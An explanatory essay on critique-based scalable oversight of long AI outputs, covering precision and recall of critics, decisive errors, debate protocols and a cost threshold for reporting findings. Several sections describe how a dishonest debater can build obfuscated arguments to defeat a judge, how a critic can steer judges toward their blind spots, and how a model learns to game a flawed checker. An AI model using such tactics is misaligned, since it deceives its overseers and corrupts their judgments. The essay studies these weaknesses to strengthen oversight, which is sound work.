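# Critique-based oversight of long AI outputs: finding and reporting the decisive errors

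## What a critic does and why some errors matter more than others

Critique-based oversight is a way of checking the work of AI systems. One person or model, the critic, examines the work and states what is wrong with it. Another, the judge, uses the criticism to decide whether to accept the work. Journals have long used referees in this way, and companies have used auditors. AI researchers adopted the approach because language models now produce proofs, code changes and research reports that take longer to check than most readers have time for, and because the decision to accept or reject them can have important consequences.

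Developers train models partly on human ratings, which push a model towards the kind of answers people rated well. Users also judge a model's work whenever they merge a code change or act on a report. A user's misjudgment does as much harm as the bad work it lets through, but a misjudgment in training can spread further, because the model may learn from it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that people struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model that learns from their ratings may come to produce work that looks good but contains errors they systematically miss. A critic is one form of what researchers call scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge alone.

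A finding is a critic's report of one error, and a critique is a set of findings. A false finding is a report of an error that does not exist, and a nitpick is a report of a real error too minor to be worth the reader's time. Precision is the share of a critic's findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that the critic reports. If a document contains sixteen errors and a critic reports ten, eight of them real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Raising one usually lowers the other, since a critic that reports every suspicion will catch more errors but also make more false findings.

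### Finding, sorting and reporting

A critic has to find errors, decide which matter, and report those in a form a reader can check. Much of the literature treats these tasks as a single skill, but a single score for "critique quality" doesn't show which task the critic did badly.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assessed correctness, significance and evidence separately. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A rater first decided whether the criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper. If it was correct, the rater judged its significance, giving the lowest grade to points the reviewer should have left out. If it was at least marginally significant, the rater then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence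 for it.

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. On a composite of all three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human 48.2%. Some of this advantage may come from the AI reviewers' instructions to make at most five criticisms per paper, which gave them a reason to leave out minor ones. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Even so, being too critical of minor issues was one of the AI reviewers' recurring weaknesses, according to the scientists' comments.

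In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at writing a concrete criticism of it that people understood. This gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Testing only whether the models could recognize flaws would therefore have overstated how much they could help a reader. The experiments used early models and short summaries that a person could evaluate in about ten minutes, so they show that the gap can exist but provide little evidence of its size today.

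Sorting findings matters because even a true one takes effort to read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They say that pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook may do more harm than good. They want the expected benefit of each finding to exceed the expected effort of checking it plus the damage if it is false.

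### A ten-step report

Suppose that a town council asks a model whether its public buildings stayed within the limit on electricity use for 2025. The model works in ten steps:

1. It states the question.
2. It counts the buildings on the register and gets 41. There are 43, but no later step uses the count.
3. It identifies the meter records.
4. It gives the council's limit as 5,000 kilowatt-hours. The unit should be megawatt-hours.
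5. It checks that every meter was working.
6. It restates the limit, correctly this time, as 5,000 megawatt-hours.
7. It looks up the year's consumption and finds 4,800 megawatt-hours. That is the figure for 2023. The figure for 2025 is 5,300.
8. It confirms that the council granted no exemptions.
9. It compares 4,800 with the limit.
10. It concludes that the buildings stayed within the limit.

The conclusion is false. Steps 2, 4 and 7 are local errors, which means that each is wrong in itself. Step 2 is the first error, and correcting it changes nothing that the council cares about. The same goes for step 4, which the model had repaired by step 6. Step 7 is the decisive error: put 5,300 in its place, let the remaining steps follow, and the answer comes out right. Step 9 contains a false number but makes no fresh mistake. It is a symptom of step 7. (Changing the number in step 9 alone would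 also rescue the conclusion, which is why formal definitions look for the earliest step whose correction would be enough.)

Suppose three critics review the report. The first lists every error in order, at steps 2, 4, 7 and 9, so its recall is perfect. A patient reader will reach step 7 and see how it affects the answer. A reader in a hurry will check the miscount and then the unit, find both harmless, and reasonably guess that the other errors are harmless too. Another reader may reject the report because four errors in ten steps looks like careless work. That verdict happens to be right here, but the same reader would also have rejected a report with the two harmless errors and a correct step 7.

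A critic that stops at the first error reports only the miscount. The reader counts the buildings, agrees that there are 43, sees that the number doesn't affect the argument, and accepts a false conclusion. Stopping at the first error makes sense for a chain of deductions, where every step depends on the one before, but many reports are not structured that way.

The critic that names only step 7 sends the reader to one column heading in one table, and the reader can reverse the answer within a minute or so. But the reader doesn't learn that the register holds 43 buildings, not 41, which will matter if a clerk copies the 41 into next year's maintenance budget. Whether an error is decisive depends on which result the reader needs, and a critic that doesn't know what the work is for can only guess. The reader also can't infer from one finding that the other nine steps are sound.

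The last two critics get the same precision and recall, the usual scores. Each correctly reports one of the three local errors and nothing else, so both have a precision of 100% and a recall of one third. Yet one of them leaves the council with the wrong answer. To tell them apart, a test has to record which errors matter as well as which exist.

The wording of a finding also affects how useful it is. "The consumption figure looks doubtful" and "step 7 uses the 2023 column; the 2025 column reads 5,300" describe the same error, but a reader given only the first has to repeat the critic's search.

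### What errors in long outputs look like

The town report is an invented example, and its single bad lookup among mostly sound steps may simply suit the argument. The best evidence on whether real errors cluster like this comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 language models on long sequences of edits to real documents in 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography.

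Round trips made it possible to measure damage without having experts write a correct answer for every edit. In a round trip, a model is told to transform a document and then, in a fresh session, to undo the transformation. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content counts as damage. A program written for each field parses the two versions and scores their similarity. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Each run chained ten round trips, or twenty interactions.

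By the end, the three strongest models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and at 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

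Most of the loss came from large drops within a single round trip. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score fell by ten points or more. Such failures made up 81% of the total loss for GPT 5.4, about 86% for the other two leading models, and even more for most of the weaker ones. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had suffered a critical failure after the first round trip, but 38% had after the tenth, so someone who checked an early edit and found it clean would have learned rather little about the final document.

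The kind of damage depended on the model's strength. For weak models such as GPT-4o, deletion made up 70% or more of the loss, and a reader may notice deletion because the document shrinks. For the Claude 4.6 models, deletion made up only about a quarter, and the rest was content that remained but was wrong. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too generously when they resembled the originals. When GPT 5.4 compared both versions of a document and rated their equivalence, its ratings correlated only moderately with the field-specific scores (0.63 overall, and 0.47 on the harder pairs, where the two versions were of similar length).

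So the study supports the description "sparse but severe", though "severe" needs qualification. A ten-point drop measures how much of a document changed, not how the change would affect someone relying on it. One wrong digit in a crucial cell might lower the score by less than ten points. The study's critical failures are therefore not the same as decisive errors, though the two may often coincide. The method also cannot show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage.

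Nobody checked the work between steps. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers' own follow-up, calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that Python code lost less than 1% on average. It argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no figures for the reduction. A verification loop is a kind of critic, and how much it helps depends on whether it catches the few edits that cause most of the harm.

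### Oversight per hour of human time

Researchers often define scalable oversight by a difference in ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Under both definitions, oversight is difficult because the overseer cannot tell good work from bad. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz instead defines it by the requirement that the human ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

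The definition by rates fits the town report better. Anyone who can read a table could find the error in step 7, but whether anyone does depends on how long they look, which depends on how many other reports they have to check.

A reviewer with five hours a week and twenty code changes to read can give each change fifteen minutes. If the number of changes doubles, each gets seven and a half minutes, and the reviewer no longer has time to find an error that takes ten minutes to find, even though the error is no harder to understand. A critic that leads the reviewer to the error in two minutes solves this problem, and it need not be cleverer than the reviewer to do so. For most of the work that AI systems do at present, the right measure of a critic seems to be how much it improves the quality of the decisions a reviewer can make in an hour.

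Bad findings also take up a lot of the reviewer's time. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on their 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. A working reader would probably be quicker, because the scientists were also writing comments for a research project. But at anything like that pace, a critique with a dozen findings takes almost two hours to check, and the reviewer in the example has only seven and a half minutes.

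*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged code changes. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

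The study found no sign that this led to a serious decline in quality. The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps the skipped reviews would have caught little, or perhaps the automated reviewers, which by the end covered about 84% of changes, caught what human reviewers would have. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a short-term measure and miss many defects. The records do show that, at one firm with unusually generous AI budgets, human review with written comments grew much more slowly than the volume of changes.

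The argument from time has a limit. Some errors may be so subtle that finding them would take more hours than any project could spare, which would make them impossible to find in practice. Reading faster would not help with these errors, but a critic might, if it can reduce the disagreement to a piece small enough for a person to settle.

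## Theory: narrowing a dispute to a single checkable step

Research on cloud computing offers an exact method for reducing a large disagreement to a small one. A client with a weak computer pays two servers to run the same long program. If their answers differ, the client has to decide which to believe without running the program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed that the client can get the right answer if at least one server is honest.

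### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps. Each server keeps a record of the machine's state after every step and sends the client a short digital fingerprint of that record, so it cannot change the record later. The two records begin with the same state and end with different ones.

The client first compares the states after step 512. If they match, the dispute arose in the second half; otherwise, there is a dispute in the first. Either way, the remaining stretch starts with a state the servers agree on and ends with one they disagree on, so the client can halve it again. After ten comparisons one step is left, and the client runs that step itself to see which server got it wrong. A program of a million steps needs only 20 comparisons.

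At each halfway point the client only has to check whether the two servers' states are the same. It can do this without knowing which server is right, so a weak computer can settle a dispute between strong ones. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on commercial cloud servers and judged it practical for both the client and the servers.

The method needs three things that AI work often lacks. First, the steps must be deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise two honest servers could diverge by chance. Second, the servers must commit to their records before the questions start, or a dishonest one could invent a new history to suit each question. Third, at least one server must be honest. If both make the same mistake, their answers match and no dispute begins, which is a real danger when both are copies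 of one language model.

"Honest" here means correct at every step, not only in the conclusion. In the report on the town's electricity use, the model miscounted the buildings at step 2, which had no effect on the result, and used the wrong year's consumption at step 7. Its record differs from a flawless one from step 2 onwards, because a full record keeps the number 41 even though no later step uses it. Halving therefore ends at the harmless miscount and never reaches step 7, though the judge still sides with the right party. But if the party with the right consumption figure had miscounted the buildings and its opponent had counted them correctly, halving would again end at step 2, and the judge would accept the false conclusion.

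### From computations to arguments

Two honest writers rarely produce the same sentences, so a judge of written work cannot settle a dispute just by finding where two records differ. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that narrows a dispute in a different way. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

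"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has abandoned her answer. The debaters don't list the beaches or average temperatures. They follow one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, and the judge takes the result as evidence about all the unexplored lines.

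Later work often uses a more regular form, recursive debate. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims that together support it, and the other, the critic, chooses one to attack. The first debater then splits that sub-claim in the same way. With four sub-claims at each of five levels, the full argument has 4⁵ = 1,024 final claims. The judge sees only the 20 claims along one path and checks a single final claim. If the original claim is false and the splits are valid, at least one sub-claim is false at every level, so a critic who can recognize it can lead the judge to a false final claim. If the original claim is true and its defender splits it truthfully, every final claim is true.

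Unlike the halving method, this procedure leaves out harmless errors. The town's conclusion depends on the limit, the year's consumption, the meters and the exemptions, but not on the number of buildings, so the miscount never enters the argument.

The other requirements of the halving method have counterparts in debate. A debater can use vague words early on and decide later what they meant. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. It serves roughly the same purpose as the fingerprint. Barnes and Christiano also let a debater attack the step from the sub-claims to the claim, since true statements can have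 a misleading implication.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to describe which problems such a game could help a judge decide. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge who checks one proposed solution, with no opponent to criticize it, can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With a debate of polynomial length, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

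Counting the prime numbers up to some very large number illustrates this. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in its lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half again. Eventually they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only some additions and one primality test, though the range may contain more numbers than anyone could list.

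The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob must always know which half contains the lie, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They base the practical case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say it is an empirical question whether this is true in any given setting.

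*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge has to read if the debaters are all-powerful. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. If there are 1,024 operations, Bob needs 10 bits to name one (a bit is a single yes or no). The judge reads those 10 bits, the result Alice claimed and the operation's two inputs, 13 bits in all. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit. This is the theoretical ideal of a critic who names only the faulty step. But the bit count measures only reading, and a step in a real argument can take much longer to understand than its length suggests.

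### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found a problem that their improved rules didn't solve. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. Quick tests show that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and is therefore prime. At least one of these claims is false. But if a critic could reliably identify a false one, they could also factor the number, and no known method does that efficiently. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because the critic has to guess again at every level.

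Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which. The critic can honestly say only that each step has a 99% chance of being right, so a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 95 steps, so the debate has saved almost no work.

The judge cannot simply distrust arguments of this kind, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound one. The critic can claim that each of 100 correct steps is probably fine but that there must be an error somewhere. In both cases the judge hears a long argument, a defender who vouches for it and a critic who can't point to a mistake. Even high confidence in each step doesn't establish that the whole argument is sound. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is only about 37%.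 Raising that chance to 90% would require roughly 99.9% confidence in each step. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments about physics problems, they found that judges would often need at least 99% confidence in the final claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Such arguments are also easy to make. The dishonest debater asserts a series of sub-claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. At least one is almost certainly false, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which either.

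Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore means little. They were more troubled by the physics problems, where, as far as they could tell, the obfuscated arguments looked just like honest ones. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose its flaws. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

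This is a harder version of a problem that OpenAI's researchers found in 2022, the gap between recognizing a flaw and explaining it. Most mistakes in ordinary work are not hidden this well. The harder version matters most for models trained to win arguments, because they could learn to produce arguments of this kind on purpose.

### Writing out every step

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to give up the splitting. The first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, the second names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little and an honest debater needs only about as much computation as carrying out the argument once. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

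An honest critic can now go through the steps one at a time instead of guessing where the flaw is. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater would have to write out why it excluded each candidate factor, a task no computer could finish.

The method requires the full argument to be written down. For a code change, this would mean documenting why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a conclusion a model reaches quickly may need an impossibly long argument before a person could check every step. Even so, the method suits much of the work that critics examine today. A code change or the record of an agent's run is usually short enough for a model to read in full, and a person short on time reads only the part the critic points to. The method's weakness is that authors skip steps, and the error may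 be in a step nobody wrote down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgments on which reasonable people differ. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. The model must state what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. Otherwise the critic wins.

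This version requires that a slight shift in the probabilities attached to individual judgments shift the probability of the final answer by no more than K times as much. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. The paper describes the number of judgments as constant when K is fixed, but the protocol's formula, taken literally, calls for about 20 million judgments of the disputed step when K is 1. The researchers presumably chose the numbers to make the proof work, and a real system would have far weaker guarantees. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways of checking the same kind of computation with a single prover and no opponent.

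### Asking how likely each claim is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but change the critic's job. The critic, whom they call the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The other debater, the prover, then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

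1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random from that probability, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
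4. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out what it implies for the question being split. On average, the prover gains if the new estimates imply that the earlier probability was off in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to point 2 with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim in dispute.
6. At the last level a human judges the claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the human's answer.

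The rewards grow from level to level, so an estimator cannot gain more by lying early in the debate than it loses when it is later caught.

The tree of 1,024 final claims shows how this deals with obfuscation. Suppose that the prover's answer is wrong because one final claim is false, and that neither side knows which. The estimator assigns the answer no chance of being right and, treating exactly one of the four sub-claims as false, gives each a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't profit from a contradiction. At the next level each sub-claim gets 15/16, and at the bottom each final claim gets 1,023/1,024. If the prover challenges this last figure as too low, it will nearly always be right and gain 1/1,024, but once in 1,024 debates it will reach the false claim and lose 1,023/1,024. On average it gains nothing, whereas an honest prover would at least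 have earned the opening reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that can match it in this way with only moderately more computation. The increase is moderate only if claims are split into few parts, because one factor in the computation is 2 to the power of three times the number of sub-claims, which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one in practice.

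### Whether ordinary outputs are stable enough

The protocol can also reject a correct answer. Suppose that the prover's answer is right and all 100 of its steps are correct. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Every estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover has very little to attack. The judge can't distinguish this case from an obfuscated argument with a well-calibrated critic, and the protocol is designed to reject both.

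It therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Suppose someone assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the sub-claims, and the probability of getting any one sub-claim wrong is at most ε. A split is ρ-stable, for a number ρ (rho), if the probability of getting the conclusion wrong is then at most ρ times ε, however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means that nobody can overturn the conclusion by casting a little doubt on many sub-claims. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

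If 8 of 12 studies show that a drug works, an estimator has to reverse two of the eight to make the claim that most studies show this false. If it picks the two at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of reversal and the claim fails every time, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 1,200 studies in the same proportions. In a proof of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, if exactly one step, picked at random, is wrong. In that case ρ is 100, and it grows with the length of the proof.

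The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal also depends on ρ, growing roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. In the tree with four sub-claims per claim and five levels, if every claim needs all four of its sub-claims, ρ is 4 and training needs about 1,024 debates, no fewer than if it picked branches at random. If each claim would still hold if any one of its sub-claims failed, ρ would be 2 and the number about 32.

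A conclusion that rests on a single fact is very stable by this definition. Its ρ is 1, because an estimator can't deny the conclusion without also denying the fact. An argument is therefore unstable because a decisive error could be in many separate places, not because one exists.

The town's conclusion needs four things to be true, so at that level ρ is 4. The total of 5,300 megawatt-hours, if it comes from 43 separate meters, is more robust. If the buildings use equal amounts and each error wipes out a whole reading, it would take three errors to bring the total below the limit of 5,000, so ρ is about 14. If every reading had to be right, ρ would be 43. A wide margin makes an argument more stable, and a conclusion that weighs many pieces of evidence often has one.

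Code is less promising. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could defend a code change with many tests that are convincing together, even if no single test is. This seems right for one function. But a change with fifty functions may fail if any one of them is wrong, and although more tests make each function more likely to be correct, they don't remove that dependence.

So the condition looks plausible for literature reviews and other conclusions that weigh evidence, but doubtful for long proofs, exact accounts and most large code changes, where one slip can make the result wrong. The paper says mathematical proofs may be too delicate, and suggests having a computer check those parts formally while debate handles the rest. The prover may also find a different, stable argument for the same conclusion, and one is enough. If there is none, the protocol will reject some correct work.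 That is safer than accepting false work, but it is still a problem for a reviewer who needs the correct work.

The guarantee also holds only on average: telling the truth is rewarded over many debates. That is useful for training a model, but the verdict on any particular report could still be wrong.

### Misread steps and scattered errors

All these methods end with someone judging one small question, and most of the theory assumes the judge gets it right. Narrowing a dispute makes a mistake at that point more serious. Suppose a judge would misread 1% of the 1,024 final claims in a sound argument, or about ten of them. If the judge checked one at random, the verdict would be wrong 1% of the time. In recursive debate the critic chooses the path, and a dishonest critic who knows the judge's weaknesses can choose one of those ten every time.

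Irving and colleagues saw a small case of this when a simple image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. Its errors were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. They had a similar worry about people, who tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Asking more raters helps if their misreadings are random, but not if they share the same misunderstanding. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions, and their 2025 paper lists systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

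The other gap concerns errors too small to matter one at a time. If a forecast multiplies 100 estimates and each is 1% too high, the result will be 2.7 times too large, but a judge shown any one estimate would reasonably accept it. The 2023 paper notes that tiny shifts can add up, and it handles them by limiting K, which restricts the computations its guarantee covers efficiently. A critic could still report that all the estimates err in the same direction. But the judge would have to look at many steps to check that finding, and these methods save time only because the judge looks at one.

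## Theory: deciding which errors are worth reporting

Narrowing a dispute to one step helps only after someone has chosen what to dispute. A critic usually has several suspicions, which vary in how well founded and how serious they are, and the reader can check only a few. OpenAI's code-review team wrote a rule for choosing between them.

### The rule and its threshold

Trębacz and colleagues put their demand that a finding be worth its cost into a formula. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost it would save, V the cost of checking it and F the damage of a false alarm, the value of reporting it is

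pS − V − (1 − p)F.

The reader pays V either way, because nobody knows whether a finding is real before checking it. F is the further damage if it is not, such as an unnecessary change to sound code. Reporting is worthwhile when the value is above zero, which is the case when

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. The critic should report a fault that would waste 120 minutes if p is above 30/140, or about 0.21. For a fault that would waste 15 minutes, the threshold is 30/35, or about 0.86. For one that would waste 5 minutes, it is 30/25, which is more than 1, so the critic should never report it. Even if the critic is certain, checking the finding takes more time than the fault would waste.

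This defines "nitpick" more exactly as a true finding for which S is smaller than V. S depends on the reader, as with the miscounted buildings in the town's electricity report.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had earlier derived a similar threshold in *When to Show a Suggestion?* for code suggestions shown while a programmer types. A tool should show a suggestion only if the probability that the programmer accepts it exceeds the sum of the checking time and any wait, divided by the time that accepting it saves. Without the wait, this is OpenAI's threshold with F set to zero. A bad suggestion takes the programmer only a moment to read, but a false report of an error in finished code can lead someone to change code that was correct.

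### Thirty minutes to spend

The threshold considers each finding alone, but a reader may not have time for everything that passes it. Suppose the reader has 30 minutes, F is still 20, and the critic has four candidates (S, V and the value are in minutes):

| Candidate | p | S | V | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 120 | 10 | 96 |
| B | 0.3 | 240 | 20 | 38 |
| C | 0.95 | 15 | 5 | 8.25 |
| D | 0.6 | 60 | 15 | 13 |

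All four are worth reporting, but checking them all would take 50 minutes. A critic that ranked them by probability would choose C, A and D, which take exactly 30 minutes to check and are worth 117.25 in total. A and B also take 30 minutes but are worth 134, so the critic should report B instead of C and D, even though B is probably false and the other two are probably true.

Seven times out of ten, the reader will spend 20 minutes on B and find nothing. The 16.75-minute advantage is an average over many reviews, so a reader who judges the critic by one afternoon's reviews may well prefer the other list.

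Choosing the most valuable set that fits a limit is called a knapsack problem. With four candidates, a critic can try every combination. With a long list, it can pick findings in order of value per minute of checking, which usually comes close to the best choice. A yields 9.6 per minute, B 1.9, C 1.65 and D about 0.9. Changing the limit can change the best choice. If the limit is 25 minutes, A and B no longer fit together, and the best choice is A and D.

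### When real errors are rare

The probability that a finding is correct depends on how often the author makes errors, as well as on how good the critic is. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 code changes and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. If 100 changes are faulty, it flags 90 of those and 45 sound ones, so its precision is 67%. Now suppose the authors improve until only 10 changes are faulty. The same critic flags 9 faulty changes and about 50 sound ones, so its precision falls to 15%. To get back to 67%, it would have to cut its rate of false flags from 5% to about 0.45%.

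If a share e of the changes is faulty, this critic's precision is 0.9e / (0.9e + 0.05(1 − e)). If a flag is the only evidence of a fault, p is 0.67 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The threshold for the fault that would take up 120 minutes was 0.21, so the critic should report it only in the first case. A critic will therefore look more precise on a test set in which half the items contain errors than it will be on a careful author's work.

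A similar imbalance appears in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), which tested a filter that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion. The filter was good at discarding unwanted suggestions, but most of those it kept were unwanted too. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranked the accepted one higher about 73% of the time. In a test on 464 suggestions, it removed 42% of those that developers rejected and only 3.5% of those they accepted. But the published rates imply that developers had accepted fewer than one in five suggestions before filtering, so they accepted only about 27% of those that remained.

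### Critics for training and critics for readers

In training, a model attempts a task many times, a critic or other checker marks each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the approved ones. Trębacz and colleagues argue that such a checker should catch as many mistakes as possible and may be over-sensitive, while a critic read by people should put precision first. The rule helps explain why. No person spends V on a training check. A false alarm denies one good attempt its reward, whereas a missed error is rewarded, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of working code often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete specification, which gives it more ways to be wrong.

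There is a mathematical case for the same split. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a checker that makes random mistakes. They define J as the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If w is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, it changes over time at the rate

−η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

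where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Only J can change the sign. If J is above zero, wrong attempts die out; if it is below zero, they take over. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

Precision falls as errors become rare, but J stays the same. The critic in the earlier example accepts 95% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones, so its J is 0.85 whether 100 changes are faulty or 10. A critic that is better for training can therefore be worse for a reader. Suppose one critic catches 95% of faulty changes but also flags 30% of sound ones, while another catches 50% and flags 2%. The first has the higher J, 0.65 against 0.48. But if a tenth of the changes are faulty, 26% of the first critic's flags are correct, compared with 74% of the second's.

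Missed errors also seem to do more harm than false alarms when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report the relevant result from Rad and colleagues' experiments. With J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's mistakes were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were approvals of wrong ones, against 20.8 with a perfect checker. (Papers on training usually count an accepted answer as the "positive", so their "false positive" is an error that the critic missed.)

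The difference is much larger when the model can learn to cause the mistake. In one experiment in the survey, a checker approved any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Such flaws can do harm even if they cause few mistakes at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared checkers that accepted wrong numbers close to the right answer. A checker that accepted them on only one side of the answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

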